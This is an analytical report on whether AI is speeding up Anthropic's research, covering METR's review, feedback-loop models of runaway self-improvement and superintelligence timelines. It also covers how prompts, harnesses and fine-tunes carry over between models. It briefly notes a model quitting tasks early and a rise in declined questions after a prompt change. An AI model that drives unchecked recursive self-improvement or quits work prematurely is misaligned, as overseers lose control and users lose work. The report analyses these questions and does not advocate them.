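Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's view. The company had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown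 calls*. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. At twice the old pace, Anthropic gains one extra year of progress per year. AI would account for about 0.8 of that extra year, so without its help the company would still be advancing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and applies it only to the present. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

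That weakens one of the arguments for the estimate. Rodriguez points out that the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But if other causes produced much of the early speed-up, the timing is weak evidence. Her other argument is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic also estimates that Claude went from doing almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 to doing about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

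Staff reports suggest a far larger effect. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A twelvefold gain for individuals could mean only a twofold gain for the company. Suppose a research project spends 45% of its time waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else 12 times as fast. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.496 of the old time. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only 2.2 times as fast.

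People also tend to overestimate such gains. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents judged that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings of a gap between how much people think AI helps them and how much it does.

Output is harder to misjudge than productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves, though not all of his colleagues at METR agree with him. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. As an illustration, if research output depends equally on code and on everything else,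 so that it grows with the square root of each, then eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the research. If AI has doubled the number of lines needed to do the same work, research output only doubles.

### A large training run or late reasoning training

Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he finds that the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. By his estimate, roughly half a year of the 1.9 years of progress that Anthropic made in the past year would be a jump.

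METR's finding about compute doesn't refute this. Developers train new base models only occasionally, so a company's compute can grow at a steady average rate and still go into one very large model. If that model comes just after the date that divides the two periods, the later line will look steeper. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. Rodriguez reports that METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. People who haven't seen that evidence have to choose between 1.4 and 1.9 partly by how much they trust METR.

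The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may instead be a delayed effect of reasoning training, since OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once, a year apart. This fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models progressed faster across the field. It would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests the lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's early scores were too low, so that it was partly catching up, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

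OpenAI's record gives nostalgebraist some support. Its researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet scores on its internal index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly more than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the whole field. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at OpenAI too, the rise would probably be closer to 28. OpenAI may benefit less from its agents than Anthropic does, or METR may overestimate AI's contribution.

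The delay needs explaining, however. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend became steeper, so a supporter of this reading would have to argue that the company began to spend heavily on reasoning training only later. The economist Karthik Tadepalli compared Anthropic with its competitors in public data to look for a flaw in METR's result. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

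Four kinds of data would help to separate the two explanations.

| Data | If reasoning training arrived late | If AI is speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of other developers' internal models | No second speed-up at OpenAI | A speed-up wherever researchers have equally good agents |
| Efficiency of Anthropic's pretraining | Improves at the old rate | Improves faster |
| Anthropic's compute for reasoning training | Rises steeply from late 2025 | No particular change |
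| Anthropic's pace in 2027 | Steady, then slower | Rises as its models improve |

The second row may be the most useful, because reasoning training improves what a model can do without improving the base model. METR saw figures for pretraining efficiency and training compute, but those figures aren't public. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, which could include them. The last row will take time to check. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic will make as much progress in the next year as it would have made in two years at the old rate, or in about 2.9 years if the pace doubles over that year.

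### The feedback loop

AI that helps with research makes better AI, which then helps more. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when a developer doubles its cumulative research effort. Software efficiency means how much capability the developer gets from a given amount of compute. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes the software four times as efficient.

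Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(−(1−1/r)).

At *r* = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, but the AI works twice as fast, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. At *r* = 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much research, so it takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows the total time for several doublings if the first takes four months.

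| Doublings of efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 20 months | 29 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 40 months | 98 months |
| 20 | 33 months | 80 months | 55 years |

In the first column, the waiting times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only 37 months. People call this runaway growth or an intelligence explosion. Real software would reach some limit first, and a training run can't shrink to nothing, so the formula indicates the direction of progress but not its end point. In the last column, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes 19 months and later ones take even longer. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, since the second doubling takes 3.6 months in the first column and 4.8 in the last.

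### How large is r?

A common way to estimate *r*, described in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an input, which is hard to decide. In figures from earlier forecasts, algorithms have improved about threefold a year, while OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year and compute for experiments may have grown about fourfold, as training compute has.

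| Research input | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.6-fold | 2.3 |
| Experiment compute only | 4-fold | 0.8 |
| Both, with equal weight | 2.5-fold | 1.2 |

These calculations are rough, but they explain why informed people disagree. People who think research depends mainly on clever researchers expect runaway growth once AI can replace them, while those who think it depends mainly on experiments expect the feedback loop to fade.

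An *r* above 1 is also not enough if experiments need chips. If researchers and experiment compute are weighted equally and the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the supply of AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so total research effort rises by only the square root of two, or 1.41. At *r* = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, so it takes 1.26 times as long and progress slows. However, better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency also let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the next doubling would again take 0.89 times as long.

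METR saw no evidence that algorithmic progress, data, or compute for training and experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Twelve months is also too short to rule out the most important limit here, a shortage of chips for experiments. Anthropic's compute is still growing, and such a shortage would appear only once research had sped up a good deal more.

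### Algorithms that pay only at large scale

Some new algorithms help large models far more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that the mixture-of-experts design makes a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If researchers find such a method and training compute then grows, they will credit the whole fourfold gain to research, although most of it came from scale. During a software-only loop, compute would stay nearly constant, so this extra gain from scale would disappear, and estimates of *r* based on past progress would be too high.

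Davidson thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. His example, again with invented numbers, covers a full year. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the new algorithms at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the true efficiency gain is 2.5 times.

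More frequent measurements would need a smaller correction, but if *r* is close to 1, a correction as large as the one in the example could move it below 1. A 3.3-fold gain is 1.74 doublings and a 2.5-fold gain is 1.32, so the corrected *r* is about a quarter lower. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, which implies that growth gradually slows instead of running away. Davidson is right that scale-dependent algorithms can't overturn an estimate far above 1, but nobody has shown that *r* is that high. He asks AI companies to publish the results of the downscaled test. The test takes little compute compared with the original training run, and outsiders would learn more about the loop from it than from another year of benchmark scores.

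### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that AI research by AI had not yet become a self-sustaining loop. METR's findings, published two months later, strengthen the case that AI speeds up research but do not overturn this judgement. In such a loop, progress would keep accelerating even without more chips or staff, whereas Anthropic's speed-up happened while its compute was growing quickly. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data this detailed.

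METR's results make a self-sustaining loop more likely soon. METR found that AI assistance produced a large gain for the company as a whole, with no clear sign of diminishing returns, and it sees a significant risk of still faster progress. If the company had shown no measurable gain, one would suspect that some bottleneck was cancelling out individuals' gains. The size of the gain surprised specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

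### Jump or acceleration?

If AI becomes a better research assistant once and then stops improving, the result is a jump. Suppose *r* is 1.2, software efficiency has been growing threefold a year, and a new model suddenly doubles research effort. Software progress doubles at first, then gradually returns to its old pace as the remaining problems get harder. The developer ends up about nine months ahead of the old software trend, and gains roughly two-thirds of that lead in the first year. METR could observe only one year of doubled progress, which is compatible with a temporary boost. To keep the pace doubled, research effort has to keep growing faster than before, which happens only if each new model helps noticeably more than the last.

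If AI keeps improving as a researcher, progress will accelerate, and the acceleration may be so steep near the end that its difference from a jump hardly matters to an observer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario assumes that this period lasts 18 months, that compute doubles every six months, and that the same compute becomes ten times as productive in research along the way. By Gan's formula, the first quarter of the distance takes 11 months, the second four, the third two and the last one. Someone testing the best model every six months would see slow progress at the first two tests and most of the change between the second and the third. The inputs are assumptions, not estimates, but any strong feedback loop produces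 this pattern of acceleration. If developers withheld models, the change would look even more sudden, because once progress is twice as fast, a six-month delay hides what would previously have been a year of progress.

Predicted dates for the loop depend on when AI takes over most of the research. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki thinks AI could bring many pretraining advances from 2027. Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter was. That is doubtful, because people usually hand over the easiest tasks first. If he is right, and Gan's scenario starts at the end of 2027, its halfway point would come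 in about March 2029, with the fastest months just after it. Shlegeris thinks a jump could come sooner, and now gives a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

A more modest acceleration should show in public data well before then. If the whole frontier advances 1.4 times as fast as Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, and developers keep releasing their models, the best ECI score in September 2027 will be about 187, compared with 181 on the old trend. That gap is far larger than the differences between editions of the index, so a score near 181 would be evidence against a general speed-up from AI research by AI, unless developers were holding back their best models.

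## How much of a workflow survives a change of model?

Test sets with human-checked answers and connections to a company's own data probably survive a change of model best, and fine-tuned models worst. Prompts usually keep working, but an update can break some of them badly, and an old prompt may not get the full benefit of a better model. Parts of a harness that make up for a model's weakness lose their value when the weakness is gone, while parts that supply memory, information or access can become more valuable. Experiments support most of what follows on prompts and harnesses, but there is much less evidence on data connections and people's skill.

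Few users can avoid the problem by staying with an old model, because developers of commercial models switch old versions off, and requests to them then fail. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates from thousands of public code changes on GitHub that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Notice periods ranged from two weeks to a year.

### Measuring carry-over

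Four test scores are enough to calculate the carry-over fraction:

carry-over fraction = (new model's score with the investment − its score without) / (old model's score with the investment − its score without).

Suppose a model scores 60% with a one-line request and 80% with a carefully written prompt. The next model scores 85% with the one-line request and 90% with the old prompt. The prompt now adds 5 points instead of 20, so the carry-over fraction is 25%, even though both scores rose. The fraction can also exceed 100%, or be negative if the old prompt lowers the new model's score.

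Very few studies report all four scores. Most keep the prompt and change the model, which shows whether the workflow still works but not whether the effort put into it still improves the results.

### Prompts

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest experiment, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image model, with at least ten attempts each. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without telling them. They then ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 to see what the better model achieved with unchanged prompts.

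People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target image than people using DALL-E 2, by about 0.19 standard deviations. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of that gain. The rest came from people writing different prompts for DALL-E 3, which were 24% longer on average. Those longer prompts did no better than the old ones when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with the newer model.

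The old prompts therefore produced better pictures than before, but somebody who kept them would have missed half of the improvement. That estimate is rather imprecise and comes from one pair of image models, so it would be a mistake to apply the 50% to text or code.

A large text system gave a more favourable result. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service product from the software company Verint, which answers questions in about 5.3 million chats a month. The team ruled out two candidate models because they couldn't keep to the required output format. It tested ten other set-ups with essentially the old prompt, and seven gave measurably more correct answers than Haiku on both test sets.

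The team then tried five rewritten prompts for one of the seven, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. It wrote two by hand and got three from automatic optimisers. None was clearly better than the original. One optimised prompt scored 8 points higher on Verint's own questions, but the model declined to answer 7.5% of them, up from 2.1%, and its score on the other test set did not improve. The margins of error were several points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

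Even a few failures after a model update can matter. Tursio, a company whose software turns questions into database queries, built its product on GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's original prompts passed every test on that model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%. The comparison favours GPT-4-32k because Tursio had developed the prompts on it, and a new model could at best match its perfect score. Still, the failures were enough to block the company's automatic checks on new code.

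Some model updates do far more damage. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared their grades with human assessors' grades. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model version. With a simple prompt, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the humans from about 58% to 37% and raised the average error from roughly half a grade to 0.8 of a grade.

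Yu and colleagues report that the newer model got wrong 28% of the judgements the older one had got right. The 28% must be a share of all judgements, because agreement in their data fell by 21 points, which would otherwise be impossible. On that reading, the update overturned nearly half of the judgements that had been right. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which were released close together, the same measure was only 2.3%.

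An average can hide such losses. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the humans more often than version 3.1 did, but it got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had got right. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. Switching to GPT-5 Mini slightly improved agreement under a second method, in which the model first rates how well the passage answers each of a list of questions. But under the same method, agreement fell from about half of all cases to less than a fifth when the small open model Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen2.5-7B, the study's largest drop between successive versions.

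### Why some prompts break

Prompts leave many requirements unstated, and different models fill the gaps differently. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 requirements for three applications, one of them a trip adviser that should warn about bad weather. They wrote prompts that each stated only half of an application's requirements. In 41% of cases, models still met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

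But these defaults were fragile. When the team swapped one model version for another, performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Between two versions of GPT-4o dated less than three months apart, the model became 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A developer who had never needed to ask for skimmable answers would have had no test for them either.

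Tursio's failures had a similar cause. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor and inferred less. For example, it no longer inferred that a question about change "over time" needs results in date order. The new prompts stated such requirements explicitly.

Stating every requirement in a prompt isn't necessarily best. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19% as they added requirements, because models struggled to follow so many at once. They also found that models met about 65% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being told to. Developers may therefore be able to remove a good part of a long prompt with little effect on the results.

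Some popular prompting tricks may never have helped much. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton researchers tested the advice to tell a model that it is a world-class expert. Across six models, such personas gave no consistent gain on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and sometimes made the answers worse. A company's own definitions and rules are worth carrying over, since a new model has no other way to learn them.

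### Harnesses

Elaborate harnesses don't always beat simple ones, even when the model stays the same. METR (2026) compared the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex with the two harnesses it normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

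METR compared harnesses by measuring time horizons with each one and resampling the results many times. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Letting Claude Code use four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

This is a test of unattended work, but people mostly use the commercial tools interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also mentions preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a harness that suits one model may not suit its replacement. The harness made a modest difference on the software-repair test SWE-bench, where Claude Opus 4 reportedly scored 67% with little more than a command line and 74% with a fuller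 set-up.

By contrast, the harness made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two harnesses. The standard harness, identical for all developers, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories.

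| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Comparing scores across the two columns overstates the jump. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. On that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

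The earlier model had gained from the same kind of change. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. With both settings on, the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

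Better memory added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Astra, a carry-over of about 150%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on a restricted set with its own version of the harness. But there is little sign that the better model needed memory less.

METR's and ARC Prize's results are consistent if what matters is whether a harness gives the model something it lacks. ReAct already gave the model the results of its actions. Claude Code and Codex added to-do lists, longer instructions and other planning help, which may not benefit a model that already plans well. But even a very capable model can't recover reasoning that the harness has deleted. At best it can write good notes, as Astra did in its own compact algebraic shorthand.

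Even the measured benefit of memory may shrink with later models. Astra already scores nearly 100% with the Provider Adapter, so if the next model takes better notes and reaches 90% in the standard harness, the adapter can add at most 10 points on this benchmark. It might still help a great deal on longer and harder work.

### What developers removed

In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described a harness for building complete applications without human help, parts of which new models had made unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it judged that it was nearing its context limit, so the engineer's team had made the harness stop the model at intervals, clear its context and start a fresh copy with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not finish early in this way, and the engineer dropped the resets. By the formula above, the resets' carry-over fraction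 was roughly zero.

The harness also split the work into "sprints", each devoted to one feature. The engineer removed the sprints when Claude Opus 4.6 arrived, and the new model then worked for over two hours building a music program without them. The engineer kept the planner, which turned a short request into a full specification, because without it the model built something with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, which tried out the finished program and found, for instance, that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

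The evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably by itself, but it still helped on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. A developer who uses a better model for the same jobs will therefore find more of the workflow to remove than one who moves on to harder jobs.

It takes work to find out which parts of a harness still matter. The engineer first cut the harness back drastically, but performance fell and it was unclear which cut had caused the drop. Removing one component at a time worked better. This first-hand account covers a few builds with no repeated trials, so it's good evidence that parts of a harness can become useless, but weak evidence of how often they do.

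A model can also make parts of a harness redundant by writing its own tools. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote map readers, route finders and planning programs for each game. Building such tools by hand may not be worthwhile if the next model can write them during the task, though it will still need a place to run code.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples. This changes the numbers in that particular network, and the changes don't simply transfer to a different one. If the developer retires the original model, the tuned version normally becomes unavailable too.

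Kim compared the code changes that projects made when a model retired:

| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval of documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The last row covers only 62 cases, and Kim sorted the applications by clues in their code. In a sample of migrations that two people checked by hand, the three heavier types needed between 224 and 411 lines, so fine-tuned applications may not stand out as much as the table suggests. Lines of code also measure the work of migrating, not the benefit lost.

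The examples used for fine-tuning may outlast the tuned model, because a company can use them to train its successor or turn them into a test set. Training the successor may not be worthwhile, though. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning brings out an ability in models too small to have it otherwise. A larger model may have that ability without tuning, in which case tuning it on even good examples would no longer give an advantage.

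### Test sets

A test set with human-checked answers doesn't depend on any model. Yu and colleagues used human grades from 2019 and 2020 to find faults in models released in 2026. Casey's team graded 146 answers by hand and notes that this has to be done only once per test set, and that the grades can then be reused with other models and other automatic scoring methods.

Human grades are especially useful when another model does most of the scoring, since they show how often that model is wrong. If it approves a known share of correct answers and a known share of wrong ones, then

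true share correct = (share approved − approval rate for wrong answers) / (approval rate for correct answers − approval rate for wrong answers).

On HotpotQA, a public set of questions, Casey's best automatic scorer approved about 88% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On Verint's own questions, it approved 91% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones. If it approved 80% of a new model's answers, the share that were actually correct would be about 90% on HotpotQA but 80% on Verint's questions. Casey and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation that also accounts for the small samples.

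Automatic scoring carries over badly by comparison. In Yu's experiment, replacing a scoring model with its successor changed a large share of the grades. A company that updates its product and its scorer together could see results rise or fall without knowing which change was responsible. It can fix this by testing the new scorer against the old human grades.

Test questions stop being useful when models answer nearly all of them correctly. Casey's team had to discard SQuAD, another public test set, because the models gave too few wrong answers to evaluate the scorers. Tests built from past failures can also miss new kinds of failure. Tripathi and colleagues found that their existing tests covered only current use, and added 110 questions from real workloads at three levels of difficulty.

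Many projects have no test set to carry over. In Kim's study, only 4.5% of the code-change descriptions mention one. Most projects just replaced the old model's name with a new one. Their prompts may have worked as well as before, or the owners may not have checked.

### Data connections and permissions

A better model still can't read a customer database without access to it, so data connections should keep their value. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service designed on that assumption. It separates the harness from the record of past events and from the tools and data, with simple interfaces between them, so Anthropic can replace the harness for a new model without changing the rest. Anthropic chose this design in expectation of further changes, but didn't measure how much work it saves.

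The connections may still need changes. In Kim's study, applications that retrieve documents had a median of 155 added lines. In some cases, this is probably because a search index built with one model's numerical representations of text doesn't work with another's. The owner then has to rebuild the index, but the documents and the right to use them are unaffected.

Permissions can go out of date in a less obvious way. Anthropic's service originally ran the code Claude wrote in the same place it kept passwords and access tokens. Anthropic could have given each token very limited powers, but it notes that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token. Instead, it stored the tokens where that code can't reach them. This kind of safeguard should last longer than one that works only because the current model isn't clever enough to get around it.

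### People's skill

The DALL-E experiment is the most relevant evidence, but it's indirect. Each participant used only one model, so the results can't show whether practice with DALL-E 2 helped anybody use DALL-E 3. They do show that people learned quickly. None of the participants was an expert in writing prompts, the median session lasted 22 minutes, and people at all levels of performance seemed to benefit from adapting.

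The better model also slightly narrowed the gap between strong and weak users. Skill at getting good results from a particular model may therefore lose value, because newcomers can learn the new model quickly and need less skill to use it well.

Automation was a poor substitute for this learning. When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts, it removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, often because it added details or changed the meaning. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and didn't know what picture people wanted to copy, and current models may do better. But Casey's automatic optimisers gave no clear gain in 2026 either.

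Knowing what a good result looks like probably stays useful longer than knowing how to phrase a request. Anthropic's engineer had to read the evaluator's records, find judgements that seemed wrong and correct its instructions several times before it graded sensibly. A new model may need different instructions, but the engineer can judge them by the same standards.

### Likely carry-over by component

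The ratings below are judgements, since only the harness figures come close to a measured carry-over fraction.

| Component | Likely carry-over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that state the task and its rules | Medium | Half the possible gain in Jahani and colleagues' experiment; good results at Verint; severe failures after some updates in Yu's experiment |
| Prompt tricks such as expert personas | Low | No consistent benefit to begin with, according to Knowledge at Wharton |
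| Harness parts that make up for a weakness | Low | Anthropic's account of removing resets and sprints; no gain from elaborate harnesses in METR's test |
| Harness parts that supply memory | High | Larger benefit for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, on different sets of games (ARC Prize and OpenAI) |
| Fine-tuned models | Low | Largest code changes in Kim's study, from 62 cases; no measurement of the benefit lost |
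| Examples used for fine-tuning | Medium | Inference only |
| Test questions with human-checked answers | High | Reuse by Casey and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, until models answer nearly all correctly |
| Automatic scoring by a model | Low | Large changes in grades after some updates in Yu's experiment |
| Data connections and permissions | High | Anthropic's design account, without measurements; retrieval code often needs changes |
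| People's skill | Medium | Indirect evidence from the DALL-E experiment, which did not follow anyone from one model to the next |

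## When does it pay to build now rather than wait?

Building now is usually worthwhile if the work will have saved more time than it took by the next big change of model, or if most of its benefit will survive that change. Waiting makes sense mainly for long jobs that can't move to a better model halfway through. The returns measured in 2026 are large for individual programmers and much smaller for companies. Developers at one firm doubled their output after about nine months of AI use, but in broader data far less of the extra code became released software, and only 37% of respondents to a McKinsey survey saw any effect on profit. Researchers disagree about whether practice or better models produced most of the gain, and the value of starting early depends partly on which did.

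### The waiting rule

In 1999, researchers at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory worked out, half in jest, when a long computation finishes sooner if one starts it later. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone who waits *s* months, buys a computer and then starts will finish after

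s + C × 2^(−s/D)

months, where *C* is the length of the job at today's speed and *D* is the doubling time. Each month of waiting costs a month but shortens the job. At the start, it shortens the job by about *C* ln 2/*D* months, so waiting helps only if

C > D / ln 2.

With *D* = 18, the threshold is 26 months. The best wait for a longer job is (*D*/ln 2) × ln(*C* ln 2/*D*), after which the job itself takes the threshold time. For instance, a 41-month job finishes about three months sooner if it starts a year later.

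If speed doubled every four months, the threshold would fall to about 5.8 months. The best plan for a 12-month job would be to wait 4.2 months and then work for 5.8, finishing after 10 months instead of 12.

The rule assumes that someone buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done. People who use AI models normally rent them and can switch. If they start the 12-month job at once, keep the finished work and move to each better model as it appears, the job takes only 6.5 months. Waiting can be faster only if switching models would mean starting again, as it might when one model has to label a whole data set to keep the labels consistent.

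Waiting is also a bet that a trend will continue. *Simulations* (2012), which restates the rule for scientists, cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the owner of the 12-month job can't switch models, waiting 4.2 months saves 2 months when the forecast is right but delays the finish by 4.2 months when nothing has improved. If these are the only two outcomes, the forecast must have better than a two-in-three chance of being right for waiting to save time on average.

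If a single jump will double speed in three months, waiting for it is faster for any job that can't switch models midway and would take more than six months at today's speed. A 12-month job would finish in nine months with the wait, or in seven and a half if it could start now and switch models at the jump.

### Which doubling time to use

*D* has to be the doubling time of useful work on the job in question, or of useful work per dollar for someone with a fixed budget. The four-month doubling time of METR's time horizon is the wrong figure for *D*, because a model that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily faster at short ones.

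Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices to check, and current models already check one reliably. Doubling the time horizon may not get them checked any sooner. If the job is instead a single 40-hour task that current models nearly always fail, today's speed is effectively zero and the formula doesn't apply. The company then needs to forecast when models will be able to do the task, and can meanwhile give the work to people or divide it into parts that a model can manage.

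### How much a workflow saves before it wears out

The waiting rule applies to jobs that have an end, but a workflow keeps saving time until changes of AI model have gradually eliminated its benefit. The mathematical model below illustrates this with invented numbers and is not a result from the literature.

A workflow costs *K* hours to build and at first saves *b* hours a month, compared with using the same AI model without it. Its owner adopts new models at an average rate of *m* a month, with a carry-over fraction of *f* at each change. The average time between changes is 1/*m* months, so the workflow saves *b*/*m* hours before the first change, *f* times that before the second, and so on. The expected total is

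b/m × (1 + f + f² + …) = b / (m(1 − f)).

Suppose the workflow takes 40 hours to build and saves 10 hours a month.

| Carry-over fraction (f) | New models a month (m) | Total saving | Net of the 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 50 hours | +10 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 400 hours | +360 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 hours | −15 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 200 hours | +160 |

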